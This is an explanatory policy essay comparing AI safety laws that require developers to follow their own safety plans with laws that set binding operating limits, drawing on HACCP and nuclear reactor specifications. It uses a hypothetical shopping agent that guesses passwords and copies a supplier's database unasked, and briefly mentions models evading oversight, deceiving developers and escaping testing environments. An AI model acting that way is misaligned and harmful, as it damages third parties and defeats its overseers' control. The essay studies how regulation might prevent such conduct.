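# AI regulation that certifies developers' intended safety and regulation that sets enforceable operating limits

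## What a safety rule can require

AI safety regulation aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. Training computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a rough proxy for risk, so *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats such thresholds only as a first filter.

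By May 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety plans, which set out how a developer will assess and reduce severe risks. Statutes often call such a plan a frontier AI framework, and legislators have since based legal duties on these documents. A plan-based rule requires a developer to write, publish or follow a safety plan but leaves most of the plan's content to the developer, much as a law might require a bus company to write down how it trains its drivers and then train them that way. An operating limit, such as a speed limit, is a condition set by an authority that a system or company must stay within. Crossing it is itself a violation, whatever the developer planned or meant.

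Two further kinds of duty apply once something has gone wrong. An incident duty requires a developer to report certain events ("critical safety incidents" in California's statute) to an authority. Liability requires it to pay for harm it has caused others. A law can combine either duty with a plan or a limit, and in practice most laws mix the types.

### Four questions for any rule

What a safety rule does depends on what the developer must do, what counts as a breach, who must prove the breach, and what the consequences are. The rule's name is a poor guide to these, since a statute with "safety" in its title may only require the developer to publish a web page.

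A safety rule can require a developer to produce a document, keep a system within bounds, or send a report. Liability, by contrast, prescribes no actions, so the developer has to work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost.

What counts as a breach depends partly on how specific the rule is. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that names the test protocol a developer must follow. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Both plan-based rules and operating limits can be vague or specific. A ban on "unreasonable risk" is a very vague operating limit, while a plan-based rule can spell out every heading the plan must have. Enforcement may also depend on how a regulator interprets the wording. Under the AI Act, for example, it depends partly on how the European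 Commission reads the phrase "serious incident". The Commission's guidelines extend the phrase to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, but, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, those guidelines are not binding.

The burden of proof matters because the developer holds most of the evidence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a safety plan know far more about it than nearly anyone else, including the company's own board. An authority that wants to fine a developer normally has to prove the breach, whereas under a permit system the developer must satisfy the authority before it may act. In a lawsuit, the injured party must prove that the developer took less than reasonable care if the claim is for negligence,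 but under strict liability need only prove that the developer's system caused the harm. An independent verifier, an outside body that examines a developer's models or safety practices, can supply evidence to the authority, the developer or the injured party.

A company that breaks a safety rule may face a fine, a stop order, damages or no penalty. A rule may also reward compliance. A safe harbor, for example, gives a company legal protection if it meets a stated condition, such as certification. A plan that costs little to write can then give the company a valuable defense in court.

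### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

Scholars of regulation sorted rules in other industries along similar lines well before anyone regulated AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides them by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls technology-based, applies at the acting stage and specifies the equipment or steps the firm must use. A performance-based rule applies at the output stage and specifies a result, but lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write internal rules to control them.

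A regulator could require meat plants to use a particular chiller, or cap the bacteria on the finished product. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture instead required plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant charts its process, finds the points where it can control contamination, and sets its own limit for each. It then monitors those points, keeps records and corrects whatever goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best where firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring the output.

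Plan-based rules for AI are management-based regulation. Operating limits can be prescriptive ("run agents only on a network that blocks outside connections") or performance-based ("no agent may enter a computer without its owner's permission"). In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum use "guardrail" only for fixed, bright-line rules, whether prescriptive or performance-based. They compare management-based rules to a leash, which allows movement but protects people only if someone keeps hold of it.

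Liability has no obvious place among the three. To fit it in, the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a 2018 study of hazardous industries, adds a second distinction, between rules aimed at one contributor to a problem and rules aimed at the whole problem. American car-safety standards are narrow, with separate requirements for parts such as lights and brakes. Fuel-economy rules are broad because a carmaker must reach an average across its fleet but may choose how. Liability is also broad and concerns only ends, since a company must pay if an accident happens but can decide how to prevent one. Incident duties are harder to place. The National Academies would classify a disclosure rule by its purpose, so a report meant to inform outsiders is a narrow, prescriptive requirement, while one meant to make managers face their own hazards is closer to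 management-based regulation.

The labels for types of safety rules can be confusing. The National Academies found that some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", although such rules set no level of performance. Management-based rules are also quite prescriptive in one sense, since they tell managers how to manage.

Regulatory regimes rarely use only one type of rule. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a National Academies study of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway, found that regulators in each country set both narrow and broad requirements for both means and ends. The EU AI Act also mixes types. Coglianese and Crum note that it bans practices such as government social scoring outright, sets standards for the statistical properties of training data, and requires continuous risk management for high-risk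 systems.

### Acting before harm and after it

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) separate measures that prevent harm from measures that respond to it. Licences and tests before release are preventive, and incident reporting is mainly responsive. Liability is both, because the prospect of paying later changes what people do now. The National Academies' example is a wet-floor sign, which a building's owner will put up to avoid paying for injuries, even if no inspector has ordered it.

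Prevention is most valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. Curl and Rozenshtein give a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as an example of fast harm. But prevention requires foreseeing the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses, and a rule based on a bad forecast may block things that were never dangerous. Responding afterwards lets a society learn what the harms are, but only after people have suffered them, and the victims must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow and expensive.

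An authority might check a system against an operating limit before granting a permit, or wait and penalize violations. Whether a rule covers developers' plans or sets operating limits is therefore a separate choice from when it is enforced, and an operating limit does not have to be part of a licensing scheme.

### Three meanings of certifying intent

Critics of plan-based rules sometimes complain that the state is certifying good intentions. Few AI laws literally do this, but the complaint can refer to three different practices, which fail in different ways.

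A rule can require officials to approve a developer's safety plan before the developer proceeds. Management-based regulation does not need this step. American meat plants, for example, do not submit their HACCP plans for approval, although inspectors can later find a plan deficient. A plant that ships contaminated meat is in violation whatever its plan contained. Coglianese and Crum mention regulator approval as a stricter control for AI systems with a bad record, for instance where a developer's training method is already known to leak sensitive information. SB 53 does not require approval. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Where officials do approve plans, they judge a document at one moment, and the system may change the following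 month.

A safety rule can also classify a product by its declared intended purpose, the use for which its provider says it is meant. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act as a risk-based framework organized around a system's intended purpose. This approach suits a tool that reads skin scans much better than a frontier model, which may both draft letters and operate a company's servers. The final Act does not rely entirely on the declaration, because providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse. California requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, but whether the law covers a developer depends on computing power and, for the heavier duties, on revenue.

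The last is accepting a signed statement of good faith. The nearest thing in current frontier law is an exemption that involves no signature. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts any statement "made in good faith and … reasonable under the circumstances". According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption for what large developers say about following their plans. To qualify for California's exemption, a statement must be reasonable as well as sincere. The exemption also covers only the ban on misleading statements, so a developer that honestly but wrongly believed it was following its plan has still violated the separate duty to comply with that plan.

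### Compliance and adequacy

Compliance means that a developer does what its plan or the law requires, and adequacy means that those requirements are enough to make the system safe. A developer can comply fully with inadequate requirements or violate adequate ones.

Suppose a developer's plan commits it to ask every new model fifty written questions about computer intrusion, and to release the model if it refuses at least forty. The staff ask all fifty, the model refuses forty-three, and the company files the results and releases it. An auditor who checked the plan against the records would find nothing wrong. But customers will run this model as an agent, with passwords and a live network connection, and nobody has tested what it does under those conditions.

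Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of outside review: compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its plan, and adequacy reviews, which check whether the plan and its execution are good enough for the risk. Their proposals cover only compliance reviews, so passing one would not answer any of the fifty questions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published safety plans against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A plan combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores reflect whether the plans contained commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether staff kept them, so they do not measure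 safety. A young industry was also likely to score poorly against criteria from older ones. Still, a plan that leaves out most of what other dangerous industries consider basic is weak evidence that a company's precautions are adequate.

Vague wording also undermines compliance. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, and a promise only to consider something is hard to break. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own plan, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company with a loosely written plan risks less than one that makes definite commitments. The California Legislature recorded in the act that safety would depend on developers "taking due care" as well as on transparency.

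### One hazard under four kinds of rule

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to find cheaper suppliers. The agent tries common passwords on one supplier's internal price database until it gets in, then copies the contents. Neither the retailer nor the developer asked for this. Nobody is hurt, but the supplier spends $400,000 on the clean-up. The table shows how each kind of rule would treat the developer.

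| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What counts as a breach | Who must prove it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-based rule | Write a plan for severe risks and follow it | Skipping a test or safeguard promised in the plan | The authority, largely from the developer's records | A fine |
| Operating limit | Keep its agents out of computers they have no permission to enter | The entry itself | The authority; under a permit system, the developer must first show that it can stay within the limit | A stop order or penalty |
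| Incident duty | Report qualifying events by a deadline | A late or missing report | The authority, which must show that the event qualified | A penalty for the silence, not for the break-in |
| Liability | Pay for harm it is legally responsible for | Harm through lack of reasonable care (negligence), or any harm its agent caused (strict liability) | The supplier | Damages |

Small changes in the facts can change whether the developer has broken a rule or is liable for harm. If its plan promised only the fifty written questions, and it asked them, it did not breach the plan-based rule. If the agent got in but copied nothing, and the supplier lost nothing, there is little to sue over, but the agent still crossed the operating limit. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, it has a good defense to a negligence claim but no defense to strict liability.

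Whether a developer must report an incident depends on the law's definitions. In California, an unsupervised cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A $400,000 clean-up falls far below that threshold, so the developer would probably not have to report the incident to the state unless the agent had also deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

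## The case for relying on developers' safety plans

People who favor plan-based rules argue that requiring developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan is the best way to begin while so much about the technology is unknown. They know that developers can promise too little. If the developer had promised only to test its model with fifty written questions, for example, a plan-based rule would do little for the supplier whose database the retailer's agent broke into. But supporters argue that officials would do worse if they wrote the precautions themselves.

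### Leashes instead of guardrails

According to Coglianese and Crum, officials writing a fixed rule must either know which precaution works, so they can prescribe it, or be able to define and measure the result they want to require. If a regulator banned developers from using race as a variable, for example, a model could still discriminate by learning from zip codes, which correlate with race. The ban could also make it harder for the developer to find and correct the problem.

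Frontier models make the officials' job even harder because one model has so many uses. A regulator can test an AI-assisted car brake much as it tests any other brake, and Coglianese and Crum think it should. But no single test covers a model that both summarizes contracts and writes code, especially when customers keep finding new uses for it. Developers also change their models often and know more about them than any regulator does.

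This argument is strongest against rules on how to build or test a model. It is weaker against limits on conduct, because an official doesn't need to understand neural networks to forbid agents from entering computers without permission. Coglianese and Crum doubt that limits on results would achieve much either. They argue that harmful outputs are often too numerous to list, too hard to define, or impossible for an outsider to monitor. That may apply to subtly biased advice but not to break-ins, which a computer's owner can often detect.

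Coglianese and Crum illustrate the alternative, a management-based rule, with a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine what she was, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A fixed rule would have helped only if an official had anticipated the same gap. The reviewer could also have missed it, but would at least have been looking at this company's tests.

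Coglianese and Crum would keep some fixed rules alongside developers' duty to plan for safety. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to hurt themselves, because people already understand that risk and agree on a sensible response. The planning duty would remain for harms that nobody has listed yet.

Supporters also cite evidence from other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that adopted pollution-planning laws, and foodborne illness fell after HACCP food-safety rules were introduced. Researchers could detect these effects because people were already counting emissions and illnesses. Frontier AI has no equally good data, so a legislature that takes the same approach may not be able to tell whether it works.

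### Acting before the evidence is in

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" about when to regulate. If they act too early, they may lock in ineffective policies, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues think SB 53 eases the dilemma because it produces evidence while it regulates. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

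On this reasoning, even a mediocre plan can be worth requiring. Suppose five developers publish plans, and three of them test their agents with live network connections. Officials learn that such testing is practical and can ask the other two why they don't do it. If the legislature had written a detailed testing rule a year earlier, it might have required all five to test their agents with fifty written questions instead.

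But this argument depends on checks of developers' safety claims. Without those checks, officials would have only each developer's own account of its safety and could not tell whether it was well supported or just well written. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents, and they write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". One member of the writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI.

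John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, defends mandated transparency in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks lawmakers should begin there because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and because a legal duty to disclose holds developers to their safety commitments. That duty matters because many of the commitments came before the laws. Legislators recorded in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. A developer can drop a voluntary plan when a competitor gets ahead, but if a statute requires it to follow the plan, it must at least amend the plan publicly to drop a commitment.

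Plan-based rules are also more likely to become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes for frontier AI. It finds that the heaviest approaches failed in American states, while moderate ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He signed the more moderate SB 53 a year later. A modest law protects more people than an ambitious bill that fails. But critics can use the same finding to argue that a law that mirrors what companies already do may not change much.

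### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three states use nearly the same wording, but as of December 2026 only California's requirement to have a safety plan is in effect. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Parts of it take effect in January 2027, but it does not require developers to have a plan until January 1, 2028.

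All three laws cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A covered developer must have a safety plan only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers need only publish a basic report with each new model that includes its release date and intended uses. Companies that only use or build on somebody else's model, like the retailer in the earlier example, fall outside the New York law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

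The plan must address ten topics. The developer must explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before deploying the model or using it widely inside the company. The plan must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Finally, the developer must describe how it takes account of recognized standards, how it updates the plan, and how it uses internal governance to make sure staff carry out the plan.

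The developer decides what to write about each of these topics. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording gives an official better grounds for rejecting a one-line answer, but neither wording sets a minimum. A developer that wrote that it uses outside assessors when it judges them useful would have described its approach.

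The developer must review its plan at least once a year. It may change the plan at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws requires an official to approve the change or sets a standard for the justification. The new plan can be in use for up to a month before anyone outside the company sees it.

The California Legislature has made large developers' safety plans enforceable. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the plan, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the plan. Readers can compare those summaries with the plan, although the developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears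 on security. Under the penalty section that California enacted in 2025, a developer that fails to comply with its own plan commits a violation even if nobody is hurt.

The developer that promised fifty written questions would violate SB 53 if it asked only twenty because the launch date was close, even if the model were perfectly safe. If it first amended the plan to require twenty, and published the amendment on time with the explanation that the other thirty were redundant, it would have kept to its plan. If the explanation were false, the state might still pursue it for a misleading statement, but a developer that sincerely and reasonably believed the explanation would have done nothing unlawful.

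| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Material changes to the plan | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the plan | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
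| Who can bring the case | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. California's bill once had a maximum of $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators cut the maximum to meet opponents' concerns and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. A penalty of this size will not deter a company that expects to earn billions from an early release. It may still matter to a company that does not want the state's Attorney General to accuse it in open court of breaking its own safety promises.

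New York puts an office within its Department of Financial Services in charge and lets it make rules, including further requirements for reporting and publication. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts but contains nothing about safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence, though it resembles one.

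*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor would catch the company that asked twenty questions instead of fifty, but the act does not clearly require anyone to judge whether the plan is adequate. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce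 the law.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model above its training threshold, a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

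The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, while one that refuses must show this in some other way. The code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to write a safety plan and give the Commission's AI Office a copy. In the plan, the developer defines tiers of risk and states which it would accept. Before releasing a model, it must send the office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, it must not release the model.

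This is still a plan-based rule, because the developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. But while SB 53 requires a developer to follow its plan, the AI Act requires it to assess and mitigate the risk, using the plan to do so. A developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could therefore still breach the Act. The maximum fine is also much larger than under the American laws, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

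The European scheme also covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law, according to CSIS. It includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, whereas the state laws all use California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. American developers that sell in both Europe and California must therefore plan for risks that California's law does not require them to address.

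### Intended purpose and conformity assessment

The AI Act treats high-risk systems differently, starting with their intended purpose as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if that purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone is creditworthy. It is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain products that already need outside checks, such as lifts and medical devices. Some listed systems are exempt because they perform only a narrow task and pose no significant risk.

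Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, then signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for products whose safety laws already require one. So the state often relies on a signed statement here as well, although the provider must hold technical documentation to support it and regulators can inspect the system later.

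Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Assessing a system against its intended purpose works well when the system has only one use. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, an assessor knows what data to ask for, which mistakes matter and who will be harmed by them. Coglianese and Crum point out that the Act also makes the provider consider what knowledge and training it can expect users to have. A provider can do that for recruiters but can hardly do it for everyone with an internet connection.

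A frontier model has no single purpose to assess. Its developer might truthfully describe it as a general assistant for text and code, which is not on the list of sensitive uses. A recruiter can still paste in forty applications and ask it for the best five. Under the Act, somebody who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. It seems fair to put the burden on the person who chose the use, but the recruiter did not train the model and cannot inspect its training data.

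An agent's declared purpose also doesn't show what it will do to reach its goal. The retailer's agent had a harmless and honestly described purpose, finding cheaper suppliers, but it broke into a database. Assessors who asked about foreseeable misuse could still have missed this risk, because nobody misused the agent. The danger came from its ability to guess passwords and its access to a network, and neither would appear in a statement of purpose.

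European lawmakers ran into this problem. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and according to CSIS the EU then "scrambled" to modify it for generative models. This led to the systemic-risk chapter, which is based on a model's capabilities and uses training computation as a proxy for them. A high-risk product built on a frontier model can still fall under both sets of rules, with the model's developer responsible for meeting the systemic-risk rules and the product's provider for meeting the high-risk rules.

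### The voluntary version

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of October 2026 is the voluntary version of the same approach. A developer that joins such a commitment accepts responsibilities that no legislature has imposed on it, so it breaks no statute if it later falls short. The commitment's timing was also political. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that at the end of September, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, executives of the top AI companies met President Trump to endorse self-regulation over government oversight.

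Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. CSIS counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared, and reads this as a sign that companies want flexibility and discretion, not necessarily less safety. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell which motive a company has until a safeguard would delay a profitable release.

A voluntary commitment can become legally enforceable under California's SB 53. The law requires a large developer's plan to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the developer copies a voluntary commitment into its published plan, California can fine it for breaking that commitment. A developer that doesn't want to be bound can leave the commitment out of the plan or word it more loosely.

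### Can a developer write itself an easy plan?

A developer can make vague promises in its safety plan, and it has a reason to, since vague promises are harder to break than definite ones. Supporters of plan-based rules have two replies to this objection.

One reason to rely on developers' safety plans is that publishing them exposes the weak ones. A safety researcher inside a company can show managers that a rival promises more. Customers, investors and journalists can make the same comparison, and legislators can see which practices are already common enough to require of every developer. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve companies' plans only because the companies had published them.

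Those scores also show the limits of this reply, since the plans were public and still scored poorly. The companies wrote them before SB 53 took effect, so the law may have improved matters since, but publication by itself had not produced thorough plans. A bad score causes a company some embarrassment but does not oblige it to do anything, and customers who want the most capable model may never look at the score. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that firms can "go through the motions" of planning unless regulators keep watching and somebody audits the work.

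The other reply is that plans are a first stage. Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators begin with broad principles and move toward specific rules over time. At first, the law would require developers to follow principles for safe development and deployment. Regulators would watch closely how each developer interpreted them, and would urgently hire people with the expertise to judge. As they learned which practices worked, they would turn them into rules. This could happen faster for some subjects than others. A well-understood security measure, for example, might become compulsory years before anyone knew how to write a rule about models that deceive their developers.

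Schuett and colleagues base the proposal on the assumptions that people still understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The case for leaving matters to developers should therefore weaken as knowledge grows. The proposal also needs a regulator that can oversee developers. A state that requires plans but hires nobody able to judge them will not learn enough to write the rules later.

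States have already tightened this approach somewhat. Illinois adopted California's model and added a compulsory audit. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verifiers of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November, the California governor's announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that would go much further. The state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could also order an emergency shutdown, the kind of power that CSIS, writing about events up to June, had described as losing support.

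These are recommendations, not law, and requirements can be weakened as well as strengthened when companies object. Legislators removed SB 53's audit requirement and cut its penalty before it passed. Schuett and colleagues hoped that regulators would learn from watching developers carry out their principles. But the governor's announcement followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, so as California considered firmer rules, it was learning at least partly from safeguards that had already failed.

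## The case for enforceable operating limits

California, New York and Illinois can punish a developer for breaking its safety plan, but not for promising too little in it. Supporters of operating limits want the law to reach developers that follow weak plans, too.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues for enforceable limits in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law. ARI says that a company that may define safety on its own terms faces no standard at all. A requirement is a standard only if a company can fail it. A student who writes the exam, chooses the pass mark and may change both at any time will fail only through carelessness. ARI grants that the state laws were necessary steps and that developers have the deepest expertise. It would let developers advise on the standards but leave the decision to the government.

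ARI and nineteen other organizations made the same demand in a September 16 letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. They cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

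The incidents are good evidence that the companies' safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that officials would have written better ones. A ban on break-ins, however, doesn't require officials to choose the safeguards. A limit also applies to competing developers at the same time, so it delays them all, whereas a developer that spends another month on tests by choice may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

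### Five kinds of limit

Some limits prohibit a use outright. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, whether distortion was the "objective" or merely the "effect", so a company can't escape the ban by showing that it meant well. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, more than twice the maximum for developers of general-purpose models. Such bans suit practices that hardly anyone would defend, though lawmakers still made exceptions for police use of live facial recognition. None of the bans covers an agent that guesses passwords while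 looking for cheaper suppliers.

Other limits are conditions for release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill under which a developer could not sell an advanced system until it met safety criteria in a program run by the Department of Energy. Evaluators would examine the training data and model weights and attack the model to find its weaknesses. Europe's Code of Practice, by contrast, lets the developer set the criteria. If the only check is at release, it comes late, because a developer may already have used the model internally for months. ARI's blueprint counts internal use as deployment for this reason.

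A limit can also require human oversight, but a developer can meet that requirement with little real scrutiny. Suppose its agents submit 10,000 code changes a day to five reviewers, who approve them all. A person has checked every change, but in an eight-hour day each reviewer has only about fourteen seconds per change. ARI proposes a stricter test of "meaningful" oversight. People must be able to intervene before an agent's work goes into use, and must do so in practice. The work must arrive slowly enough for them to assess it, and they must have the information to judge whether the system is safe. ARI would use this test for confidential reports to the government, but an authority could turn it into a limit by, for example, setting the share of agents' work that a person must examine.

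The newest proposed limits are bounds on capability growth. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) interpret this power, together with the bill's oversight powers, as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The word "specify" leaves some doubt about who sets the bound. If the developer does, and CAISI cannot reject a generous one, the bound is closer to another promise in a safety plan. Bounds on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than bounds on capability, because capability has no agreed unit.

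In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement on automated AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace this development deliberately. Chief executives can already slow their own companies, so those who signed apparently don't expect to slow down alone. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill written in response, would track automated AI development but not limit it.

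Emergency stops differ from the other limits because officials decide during a crisis what a company must stop doing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A stop order can deal with a danger nobody foresaw, but it also gives officials more discretion than the other limits do, so its supporters have to explain what would count as an emergency.

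### Nuclear technical specifications

American nuclear regulators leave much less to judgment in the moment. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36, every licence to operate a power reactor contains technical specifications that state which readings and equipment failures require action and what the operator must then do.

A reactor's safety limit applies to a quantity, such as pressure or temperature, that could damage the barriers holding in radioactive material. If a reading passes the limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and find the cause. The reactor may not restart until the Commission agrees. Automatic equipment must act at a setting below each safety limit, chosen so that the equipment corrects the problem before the reading reaches the limit.

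The standard specifications for one common nuclear reactor design, the Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, set the safety limit for coolant pressure well above the normal operating level. The coolant normally runs at about 2,235 pounds per square inch. The protection system shuts the reactor down automatically at about 2,385, and the safety limit is 2,735. If the pressure exceeds that limit, the operator has an hour to bring it back down and shut the reactor down. This requirement applies without anyone having to establish whether the staff were careless or what the company intended.

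The licence also contains "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum equipment that must be working while the plant runs. If one of the emergency diesel generators fails, for example, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before having to begin shutting down the plant. This applies even if the reactor is running normally, because the plant has lost part of its protection. Further specifications require the operator to test and calibrate the equipment on a schedule, because a faulty gauge can't reliably show whether the plant is within its limits.

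The operator proposes these specifications in its licence application, based on its own safety analysis, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. ARI wants the same division of labor for AI, in which the company supplies the expertise and the government sets the binding number.

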